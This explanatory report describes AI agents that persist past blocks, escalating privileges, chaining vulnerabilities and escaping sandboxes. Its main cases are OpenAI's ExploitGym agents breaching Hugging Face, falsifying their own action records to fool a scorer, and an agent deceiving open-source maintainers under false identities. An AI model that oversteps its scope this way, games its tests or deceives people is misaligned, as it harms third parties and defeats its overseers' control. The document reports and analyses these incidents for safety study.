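# What AI agents do when their direct path is blocked: persistence, privilege escalation and combined vulnerabilities

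## What does it mean for an AI agent to be blocked, and what can it do next?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool, reads the result and chooses again. People give agents tasks such as repairing a program, searching records or summarising a document. An agent can be blocked because a file is missing, a network is closed, a system refuses permission or the task has no solution. It can then stop or ask for help. Some capable agents look for other routes instead, and in 2026 several combined weaknesses in the systems around them to gain access that nobody had given them.

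The behaviour matters to security staff, who have to keep agents within limits, and to AI safety researchers, some of whom have long predicted that capable systems would seek access and resources as a means to almost any end. It grows out of something quite ordinary, which is trying again after a failure. The usual word for this is persistence. (Security specialists also use the word for a hidden foothold that an intruder keeps in a system, which is a different thing.)

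### The loop and its limits

At a conference in May 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted down a definition from Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic: "Agents are models using tools in a loop." Willison prefers to add that the loop runs "to achieve a goal". Here, "goal" means only the task that somebody set, which leaves open whether agents have goals in any stronger sense.

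The model itself produces only text. Software around it treats some of that text as requests, such as to open a file or run a command, carries them out, and adds the results to what the model reads next. An agent learns almost everything about its surroundings during a task from these results. Anthropic's engineers, in December 2024 guidance that Willison's *Building effective agents* quotes with approval, call them the "ground truth" by which an agent judges its progress. They add that agents can pause for a person when they meet a blocker, and that developers often limit the number of rounds. But unless the developer has built in a stop or the model chooses to pause, a failed action doesn't end the task, because the model reads the failure message like any other result and goes on to another round.

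How much an agent can do depends on its tools. Willison points out that an agent with a command line can do anything its user could do by typing commands there. Operators therefore restrict agents, most often with a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that limits what an agent can reach or change. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a controlled environment that gives a program only essential permissions and usually restricts its use of files or the network. But a sandbox for useful work is rarely sealed. In a 2026 incident report, OpenAI explains that some tasks in its research sandboxes needed web pages or software packages, so the company provided controlled ways to fetch them.

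A permission is a rule a system applies about who may do what, such as which accounts may read a folder and which may also change it. To show which account it is acting for, a person or program presents a credential, such as a password, token or key. One of NIST's definitions of *credential* is "Evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority." Many systems check only the credential, so a password that someone pasted into a document and forgot will work for anyone who finds it, including an AI agent.

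An agent's scope is the set of systems and means that its task and instructions permit it to use. Ideally, the permissions on a machine would match that scope exactly, but often they don't. An administrator may forget to give the agent access to a folder it needs, or leave open one it doesn't need. Permissions are therefore evidence, but not proof, of what the owners intend.

### Four kinds of block

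Suppose a manager asks an office agent to summarise the quarterly sales report, but the agent can't open it. Any of four things may have gone wrong.

| Kind of block | What has happened | What getting past it would amount to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | The file server has crashed | A repair, or a wait |
| Absence | Someone deleted the report, or nobody has written it yet | Finding another copy, if one exists |
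| Access control | The server refuses the agent's account | Overriding a decision about who may read the report |
| Instruction | A written rule tells the agent to leave finance files alone | Disobeying the rule |

A person would treat these four cases very differently. Retrying after a crash is diligent, but retrying with a different key after a refusal is not. Yet the agent can get nearly the same message in all four cases, that it could not open the file.

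Part of the reason is that error messages are short and general. A closed network and a crashed server both produce a connection timeout. Some systems are vague on purpose. Many web services return "not found" for private pages as well as missing ones, so that outsiders can't learn which pages exist. Instructions are usually written in plain words that the agent has already read, but companies also enforce written rules with automatic checks, and the agent then sees a breach as another failed action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 account of the permission system in the company's programming agent, describes refusals that return to the agent as tool results with a reason attached, which many other systems don't provide.

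So an agent has to guess whether it has been refused or has hit a fault. If it always assumes a fault, it will try to repair access controls that are working as intended, but if it always assumes a refusal, it will abandon work that a second try would have finished.

A single block can be of several kinds at once. OpenAI reports that in May 2026 an agent in training received a spreadsheet task with links to files on the internet, which its sandbox did not let it reach. The access control was working as designed, but for this task it meant the files were missing. The block was also OpenAI's mistake, because the company had not intended to set a task that the agent could not complete.

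### Five responses, from stopping to breaking in

If an access control on the server refuses the office agent's account, the agent has five broad options, each further from what the manager has clearly allowed.

The agent can stop and tell the manager that the server denied it access to the report and that there is no summary. Being honest about this matters as much as stopping. An agent that instead builds a summary from last quarter's figures and submits it without comment has also given up on the report, but has hidden this from the manager. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, lists giving a watered-down version of a task without saying why among the faults of an assistant.

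The agent can ask the manager, who may be able to grant access or send a copy, or may explain that the report is off limits, which would tell the agent what kind of block it faces. Asking and stopping are both forms of a safe stop, in which the agent seeks help or ends the task and honestly explains why it cannot finish within scope. Either can make the agent less useful. A manager who has to answer ten questions a day may doubt that the agent is worth using, and Anthropic's list of faults also includes checking in more than necessary on simple tasks.

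The agent can try another permitted route. The manager has given it access to her mailbox, and on Monday the finance department sent her the report as an attachment, so the agent summarises that copy. This overrides nobody's decision, because finance chose to let her read the report and she chose to let the agent read her mail. She would probably want this, but the agent should mention where its copy came from, in case finance closed the folder because the figures were wrong.

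The agent can use access that someone left open by mistake. While searching the shared folders, it finds an old note containing a colleague's password, signs in as the colleague, and opens the report. This is outside the agent's scope, because the manager asked only for a summary. She didn't offer the colleague's account and had no right to. But the agent didn't have to break any security control, and it saw no error. The loop returns a message when a system refuses a request, but here the system accepted a login it should have refused. An agent that learns its limits only from refusals won't notice that it has exceeded them.

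Anthropic describes a similar real case from its internal incident log. An agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, instead of asking, began to look for other keys, which might have belonged to another job. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager" and observes that it looks like reasonable problem-solving taken beyond what the user authorised. This makes it hard to catch, because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile.

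Finally, the agent can defeat a control. It finds a vulnerability in the document server's software, a flaw that permits something the owner did not intend, and uses it to give its own account permission to read finance files. This exceeds the agent's scope more clearly than borrowing the password did, because the server had explicitly denied this account access and the agent overrode that denial.

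The boundary therefore falls between using the mailbox and using the colleague's password. The manager may receive an identical summary either way, so the output alone would not show which route the agent took.

Computer security has two terms for what happens beyond that boundary. The first, privilege escalation, means gaining more rights on a system than one was given. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* entry, part of a public catalogue of security techniques, describes adversaries who enter a network with ordinary rights and then exploit weaknesses, misconfigurations and vulnerabilities to get higher ones. Its examples range from full control of a machine to a user account with access to one particular system, so the colleague's password would probably count. The word "adversary" doesn't fit an agent that is trying to summarise a sales report, so with agents it is more useful to look at the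 rights gained and leave the motive open.

Chaining means combining several vulnerabilities or credentials so that each opens the way to the next. The practice is much older than AI agents. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2020), called it "a commonly used tactic" in a joint warning with the FBI about intruders in government and election networks. It defined chaining as exploiting several vulnerabilities in a single intrusion. In the office, a forgotten password might open a project folder, the folder might hold a key to the backup system, and the backups might include the report. An administrator who found just one of these lapses could reasonably think it minor.

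### Workarounds that employers want

None of this makes working around obstacles suspect in itself, and human engineers do it routinely. If a programmer's usual package server is down, she can fetch the package from another server her company runs, and her manager will be glad she did. He might object if she got the same package by logging in with a former employee's account.

Companies want the same resourcefulness from agents. OpenAI calls persistence "valuable" and considers it crucial for complex tasks. It adds that it sometimes wants agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable ones in training. An agent that gave up at the first error message would be safe in a sense, but nearly useless. A surprising solution can also be legitimate. When OpenAI tested two models on hacking contests in 2024, most of the solutions the models found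 were shortcuts that the organisers had not foreseen. In one challenge, a simple technique worked where the organisers had expected an advanced one. The models still solved the assigned problem on the machine they were supposed to attack.

The useful question, then, is which workarounds an agent's task and instructions permit, and whether the agent can tell.

### A broken test in 2024

Those hacking contests also produced an early recorded case of an agent going further, described in OpenAI's *o1 System Card*. OpenAI published this safety document in September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini, two models that reason at length before they answer. The contests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. The model was a research version of o1-preview without the additional safety training that OpenAI gave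 the released version.

The exercise required the model to find and exploit a flaw in software on a separate target, but a bug in OpenAI's test infrastructure kept the target from starting. When the model could not connect, it first treated this as a network fault and scanned the network. It did not find the target, but it found a management service for the computer hosting the tests, which a misconfiguration had left accessible. The model used this service to identify the broken target and briefly tried to find out why it had not started. When that failed, it used the service to launch an altered copy of the target and got the flag from it.

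The episode starts as sensible troubleshooting and ends with the model using access that someone left open by mistake. The exercise concerned the target's software, not the host computer. Still, a model that has just been told to hack something has fewer cues that such access is off limits than an office agent does, and it would be a stretch to read defiance into what it did.

OpenAI called the behaviour "benign" and within the range of system administration that it expects models to perform. It said that its test infrastructure had stayed secure because that security did not depend on the barrier the misconfiguration had weakened. But it also saw in the episode "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources. The model had pursued the goal it was given,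 found it impossible, gathered more access and used that access to reach the goal in an unexpected way. OpenAI's two conclusions can both be true, because the first is about the harm done and the second is about the pattern of the actions.

OpenAI linked the pattern to ability. The new models were better than the earlier GPT-4o at revising a failed plan, and OpenAI observed that stronger reasoning contributed to more reward hacking, which means earning reward, or trying to, in a way that a task's designers did not intend. This happened most naturally when a task was underspecified or a bug had made it impossible. The models did not need great skill at computer hacking to do it. With twelve attempts at each hacking challenge, the final o1-preview solved 43% of those at high-school level, none at collegiate level and 7.3% at professional level, and OpenAI judged the research version to be about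 as good.

This was one attempt by one model. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (December 2024) reports that the company did not observe such reward hacking when it ran cybersecurity tests on the model's successor, the finished o1. Far larger cases followed in 2026, including one in July in which agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

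## What happened when OpenAI's agents could not solve their test?

The Hugging Face intrusion lasted three days in July 2026, but the events that led to it began two months earlier, in training runs unrelated to hacking. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) ranks it among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI.

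Most of what the public knows comes from two long reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole sequence of events. The other report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. It concentrates on what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July.

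### The test and its sandbox

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can turn a given vulnerability into a working attack. Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent a vulnerability in a piece of software, and the agent proves success by retrieving a flag. The instructions allow the agent to exploit only that vulnerability. Some of these vulnerabilities can't be turned into a working attack, so some tasks are impossible, although the designers did not intend this.

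OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products. Instead, it put each agent in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others. The agents got their software through Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages, and many sandboxes used it with the same credential. Keeping the agents off the internet and separate from each other therefore depended on Artifactory.

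Most of the agents involved ran an unreleased internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. OpenAI calls this model IM1, and the outside investigators call it HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". The other agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

The agents got past one barrier after another, and these were the main steps:

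| What was blocked | Kind of weakness used | What it gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files missing from training tasks (May) | Shared service that did not keep its users apart | A place for agents to leave each other notes |
| The internet (26 May) | Flaw in the shared service | Web access through the service |
| Control of the package service (26 June) | Flaw in the shared service | Administrator rights |
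| The internet, after a rebuild (8–9 July) | Further flaws in the shared service | Web access again |
| Hugging Face's restricted datasets (10 July) | Exposed credentials | The ability to act as Hugging Face users |
| Hugging Face's internal files (11 July) | Flaw in file handling | Credentials for its production systems |
| Hugging Face's servers (11 July) | Flaw in data processing | Agents' own code running on the servers |
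| The rest of Hugging Face's network (11–13 July) | Credentials taken from those servers | High-level access to server clusters, private code and data |
| OpenAI's research cluster (19 July) | Published flaw in an operating system, then stored credentials | Administrator rights over the cluster |

### May and June: notes in a shared service

On 8 May, an agent in training received the spreadsheet task, which linked to files its sandbox could not reach. It worked on the problem at length and tried to make the package service fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file in the service. OpenAI lists an agent writing a stray file there as early as 20 April.

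Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that was also out of reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note in the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning, suggests it did not expect an answer ("but likely no"). By the next day, other agents had begun to find such notes and add their own. OpenAI had given them the credential they used, so they did not need to exploit a vulnerability.

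Also on 13 May, two months before the attack, an agent that did have controlled web access looked for the same missing protein file on Hugging Face. It used a Hugging Face user's credential that someone had left exposed on the internet.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet, partly with information from the notes. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the notes and also saw some forbidden internet access, but this did not lead to a wider response. In unrelated research on 26 May, other agents used exposed credentials to set up a small relay on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode is connected with the July intrusion.

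A month later the agents gained control of the service itself. On 26 June, during an ExploitGym run, they exploited a zero-day, a vulnerability the software's maker did not yet know about. This gave administrator rights to the ordinary credential OpenAI had given them. They created their own administrator accounts, and within three days they could run their own code on the service.

Almost at once, on 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

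It continued until late on 4 July, when the agents' traffic grew so heavy that the service failed. Responders investigating the outage found the unauthorised administrator access. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a fresh copy on 6 July, which also erased the notes. They told JFrog about the vulnerability the same day, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

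OpenAI says the leaders who handled this outage did not know about the message board or its significance. Others at the company had already come across it twice, in late May and on 27 June. The responders repaired the server, closed the route they had found and let the same models continue. Part of the internal research model's training had taken place while the board was open.

### 8 to 10 July: the agents find each other again

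OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, many with budgets that let them run for days. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), one agent reached a public website through the rebuilt package service. By that afternoon, agents had found a new way to leave notes there.

An agent that named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started the most important message board in the evening. According to Wijk and colleagues, it had concluded after hours of work that the task was impossible, because the program discards whatever the named flaw produces. It had seen traces of other agents in the package service, so it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "We've found other agents!"

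The next morning an agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, and PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes. The new agent began assigning work to others. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with it.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the machine that hosted their sandboxes. The second tried to reach the internet from there, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it, as intended. It then got around them by going out through the package service.

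The same day, an agent searching for ExploitGym solutions found an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running for CyberGym, a related benchmark. The agent took over the application's sandbox and looked for solutions, but found nothing useful. The agents kept the access, which gave them a computer outside OpenAI with an open internet connection. Modal says that its own platform was not compromised. The agents also found an exposed credential for an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, and used the account to store their files.

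The agents' interest in Hugging Face began with a guess. PHASEONE10841 had noticed a restricted dataset there containing another model's attempts at CyberGym, and had asked on the board whether anyone had a credential. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found 14 credentials in a public dataset, checked that they gave write as well as read access, and posted them for everyone.

### 11 to 13 July: inside Hugging Face

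Early on 11 July, 38148c used a flaw in Hugging Face's file handling to read a server's internal files, which included credentials for production systems (those that serve real users). Another agent did the same and posted the method, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. At about 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 ran a command of its choosing on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI estimates that the agents went from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours.

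The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one production machine. They collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the company's private network and its internal messaging system. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets, including a 731-megabyte CyberGym file. On 13 July they altered one of the private repositories and proposed a change to its code, but the proposal was closed before it reached Hugging Face's product.

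GPT-5.6 Sol's part was smaller. One of its agents repeated the method for running code on a server, and others copied a few rows of private data.

The agents divided the work into what they called lanes, and a few of them acted as coordinators. They had conventions for asking others to wait or for vetoing a plan, which sometimes worked. One agent complained on the board that another agent's programs were blocking its queue and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause.

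At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously. All eleven agents that investigators identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed the runs, but they could not establish what it was. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

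### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company caught the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), from 20 July, still refers only to "the attacker's agents".

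OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes this lack of knowledge as one of the main revelations in OpenAI's report.

Meanwhile, agents were still active inside OpenAI. On 13 July they had used another zero-day to steal the key that the package service uses to sign administrator credentials. On 19 July agents took control of a machine that the service ran on through a recently published flaw in its operating system. From there they became administrators of a research cluster. They also read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the cloud storage where OpenAI keeps them. In a separate run, agents based on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package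 service and used it to become administrators too. OpenAI considers this activity separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face.

It did, however, lead to the discovery. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the package service's credentials. At 17:34, according to OpenAI's log, an agent captured the flag of its assigned challenge by attacking the intended software. Responders began to shut down the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

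The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and the companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model.

### How large the incident was

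Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They attribute roughly 95% of the attacking agents to the internal research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face analysed a log of more than 17,000 events.

Few of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found the board, but joining the attack was common among those that did. The investigators looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them soon took part, some only briefly, and a few refused.

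The 95% figure shows which model did most of the attacking, but not how much more inclined to attack it was than Sol, because the figure also depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched and how long it let them run. The investigators had to leave out some of the numbers about the runs at OpenAI's request.

### A check that did not exist

Strangely, the agents could already have passed the test by deriving the flags and submitting them. Within an hour of the main board's first message, an agent suggested how the benchmark generates its flags. Another agent then obtained a real flag from its own target and found that it matched. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title as the full report, calls the result a "universal cheat" and says the agents had it within four hours.

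They held back because they expected a stricter scorer. Under their instructions, they would fail if they used anything other than the named vulnerability. The paper that introduced ExploitGym, which some of them had read online, requires an agent to submit the right flag and to have obtained it through that vulnerability. From this they inferred that an automated scorer would check the record of each agent's work and reject any flag that had appeared there too early. They called agents that had already seen their derived flag "poisoned".

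OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. OpenAI wrote that the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score" and called it "a failed metagame". It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a test works in order to score well on it.

The mistake was reasonable. On the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader said that the agents had "confabulated" the scorer, but withdrew the word after another pointed out that ExploitGym's public code does penalise flags obtained by an unintended route. The mistake was also hard for the agents to discover. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so an agent that tried the derived flag could not report the result.

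Hundreds of agents therefore spent days making their cheating look legitimate. Some built easier versions of the programs they had to attack and tried to get the test to load them. Some tried to fool the scorer by falsifying the records of their own actions, and succeeded in small trials. Others tried to find out how the scoring worked. Because submission was final, they recruited volunteers among the agents that had little budget left. These volunteers were to submit their answers and leave behind a program that would report back on the scorer. One of them revealed the beginning of the command that started the scoring.

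### Answers, or the scorer?

The two reports give different reasons for the attack on Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and its summary calls this a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show what the scorer accepted.

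To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had AI agents read the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most joined. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

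These numbers are uncertain because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely and, as they acknowledge, the two motives are often hard to tell apart. An agent might want another agent's records for either purpose. Some agents had no clear plan. JAN183411, for example, reasoned that even if the logs held no solution, they might contain something new that would help the others.

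Still, the agents' beliefs about the scorer explain why they kept going, which the search for answers does not. An agent looking only for the answer could have stopped on 9 July. OpenAI's explanation fits the earlier steps better, such as the takeover of the application on Modal, where the agent was looking for a solution to its own task. OpenAI also concedes in its summary that beliefs about the scorer kept many agents working on Hugging Face when they already had the right flag. The reports differ mainly in emphasis, but the difference could affect how a company responds. A company that blames the search for answers might hide its answer keys better, which would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers.

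### How far outsiders could check

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the newsletter Platformer, said that if this had been a story posted on LessWrong, "it would have been dismissed as too on the nose". So it matters how much of the account people outside OpenAI could verify.

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited verbatim excerpts from chains of thought to thirty. The investigators state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the internal research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and they saw only one transcript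 from before the rebuild of 6 July.

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They started with about 80 transcripts and later had about 285. A check during the second visit suggested that these contained only a minority of the relevant activity, which OpenAI later put at roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They then picked 100 messages from the board at random and could trace 99 of them to agents in the enlarged collection. The figures for the board's size therefore rest on good evidence.

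The findings about motives and reasoning are less certain because people read only a small part of the material. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators had agents do most of the reading. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change a misleading description. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but they are not confident that they would have noticed any.

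Some readers objected to the terms of the investigation. One commenter on LessWrong wrote that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the same people next time. The commenter praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. The commenter proposed giving investigators the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and requiring this by law if companies won't agree to it. Another commenter thought the investigators should have withdrawn once it was clear they would not see how the agents' collaboration began. Someone replied that root causes were outside the scope of the investigation, and that this was stated in the report.

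The investigators had addressed part of this criticism in their report. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. They admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected their judgement when drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. But they stand by their conclusions, and Greenblatt calls OpenAI's sharing of data and staff time "an excellent precedent".

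The critics are right that the terms gave OpenAI far more control than an accident investigator would accept. The investigators still published an explanation of the attack that differs from OpenAI's, along with reasons to doubt their own methods. The larger problem is that they were not allowed to examine the events of May and most of June, or the takeover of the cluster on 19 July. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account of those events, though advisers hired by OpenAI checked some of its main findings.

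## What did Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Meta find in their own tests?

Within just over two weeks of OpenAI disclosing its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Meta each reported that agents in hacking tests had targeted real people or companies. None of these agents had to break out of a sandbox, because they already had internet access. Testers had left it open by mistake in Anthropic's and Meta's cases, and the UK institute had provided it on purpose.

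### Anthropic's search through its records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude, its family of models, could have obtained internet access. By the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces them to six runs by three models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. Dividing six by 141,006 does not give a rate of misbehaviour, because many of the other runs may never have had a working connection or met an obstacle.

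Irregular, an outside testing company, had built all three capture-the-flag exercises. In the prompt, Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but didn't tell them where they could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online. The models ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking in Anthropic's public products, though they had gone through their usual safety training.

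Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely in a longer analysis, published in September, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the user's name. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and came across a real business with almost the same name. It broke into that business's web application, downloaded the users' email addresses, collected chat histories and deleted an account. It stopped only when the system no longer responded. The model attacked the same business in three other runs. It recognised that the business was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

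The test environment automatically shut down the research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for it and ended up on the public internet, where it scanned roughly 9,000 targets. It tried to get into several systems, succeeded with one, and downloaded files from it. A few hundred actions later, it noticed a real company's name, concluded that the system was not part of the exercise, and stopped.

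In July, Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the research model was the newest of the three. But when Anthropic later replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome in the original run may have been luck.

### A package that fifteen real systems installed

Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. Inside the fictional environment, the model found instructions for a company's new developers to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the fictional company to install it. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches the target through software the target trusts.

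The model needed a PyPI account to publish anything. The account required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model searched for a free phone number service but didn't find one. It then tried to pay for a number by looking for ways to use online payment services and cryptocurrency that weren't its own, and failed again. Eventually it returned to the email problem, found a free provider that PyPI accepted, and opened the account. By then it had taken more than 1,300 actions since settling on the plan.

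The package stayed online for less than an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

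The obstacles were ordinary sign-up checks that websites use to keep out spammers and criminals, not part of the exercise, but the model treated each one as part of the puzzle. Early on it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then it convinced itself that its surroundings were staged. Anthropic thinks a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer just an evaluation.

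### An agent that tried to give up

In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic noticed that its first search had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs and four models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. The model recognised that it could no longer finish and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's test software. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for other routes, found the open connection and got into a third party's machine. It gained administrator access there and read personal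 information about someone connected with the owner. The run ended when the model used up its budget.

In this incident, the agent tried to stop safely, but its testers' mistake prevented it. The attempt counts in the model's favour, and Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others. Still, the model could have kept reporting that the task was impossible until its budget ran out, instead of breaking into a stranger's computer.

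Anthropic has also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs the model during a test). It withdrew that judgement in September because the judgement had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. After further experiments, it concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment. The two views are broadly compatible, because the open connection explains how the models could reach strangers' systems but not why they attacked them.

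### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, told agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve a flag. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two such networks.

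In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that the institute had not approved. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Such actions occurred in about one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs and in one of Sol's 35. This comparison could be misleading if the two models did not receive the institute's faulty prompts equally often.

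In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Willison, quoting the institute's technical report, explains that the agent had searched the public internet for words related to its task and apparently mistook the project for part of the task. A successful attack would therefore probably have exposed the project's users to the code without bringing the agent any closer to the flag.

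A human maintainer decides which changes such a project accepts, so the agent tried to persuade one to accept its change. It researched the maintainers, wrote to them under false names and used a second invented identity to vouch for the change. Someone then warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A maintainer rejected the code. Meanwhile, a member of the public had tested some of the agent's code in an isolated environment, which limited what the agent could reach.

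Agents also helped each other, as they had in the Hugging Face attack. One left public messages on GitHub, the code-sharing platform, offering to work with others on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI (2026), Sol used a GitHub credential that another company's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. It also made a server in its own test environment reachable from the internet, with attack material meant for the simulated network, but that didn't work.

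On 28 July, the fourth day of the evaluation, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. They have found no evidence of real-world harm, but concede that in several cases it was narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being alert.

### Why the agents went out of bounds

The institute names four contributing factors. First, the agents were persistent, and some of the routes they found involved deceiving people, without being instructed to. Second, the task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the agent believe it could not solve the task within scope. Third, the agents had open internet access, and the institute had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. Fourth, the institute had not told the agents not to use the internet in this way or manipulate people.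 It had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told this. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, counts five factors in the longer technical report and mentions the disabled filters among the test conditions.

The technical report also includes the prompt. It contains the instruction "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work", according to a reader who commented under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The institute had therefore asked for some of the persistence that it lists as a cause. The same reader says the prompts were faulty because agents on the harder network sometimes received the instructions for the other one.

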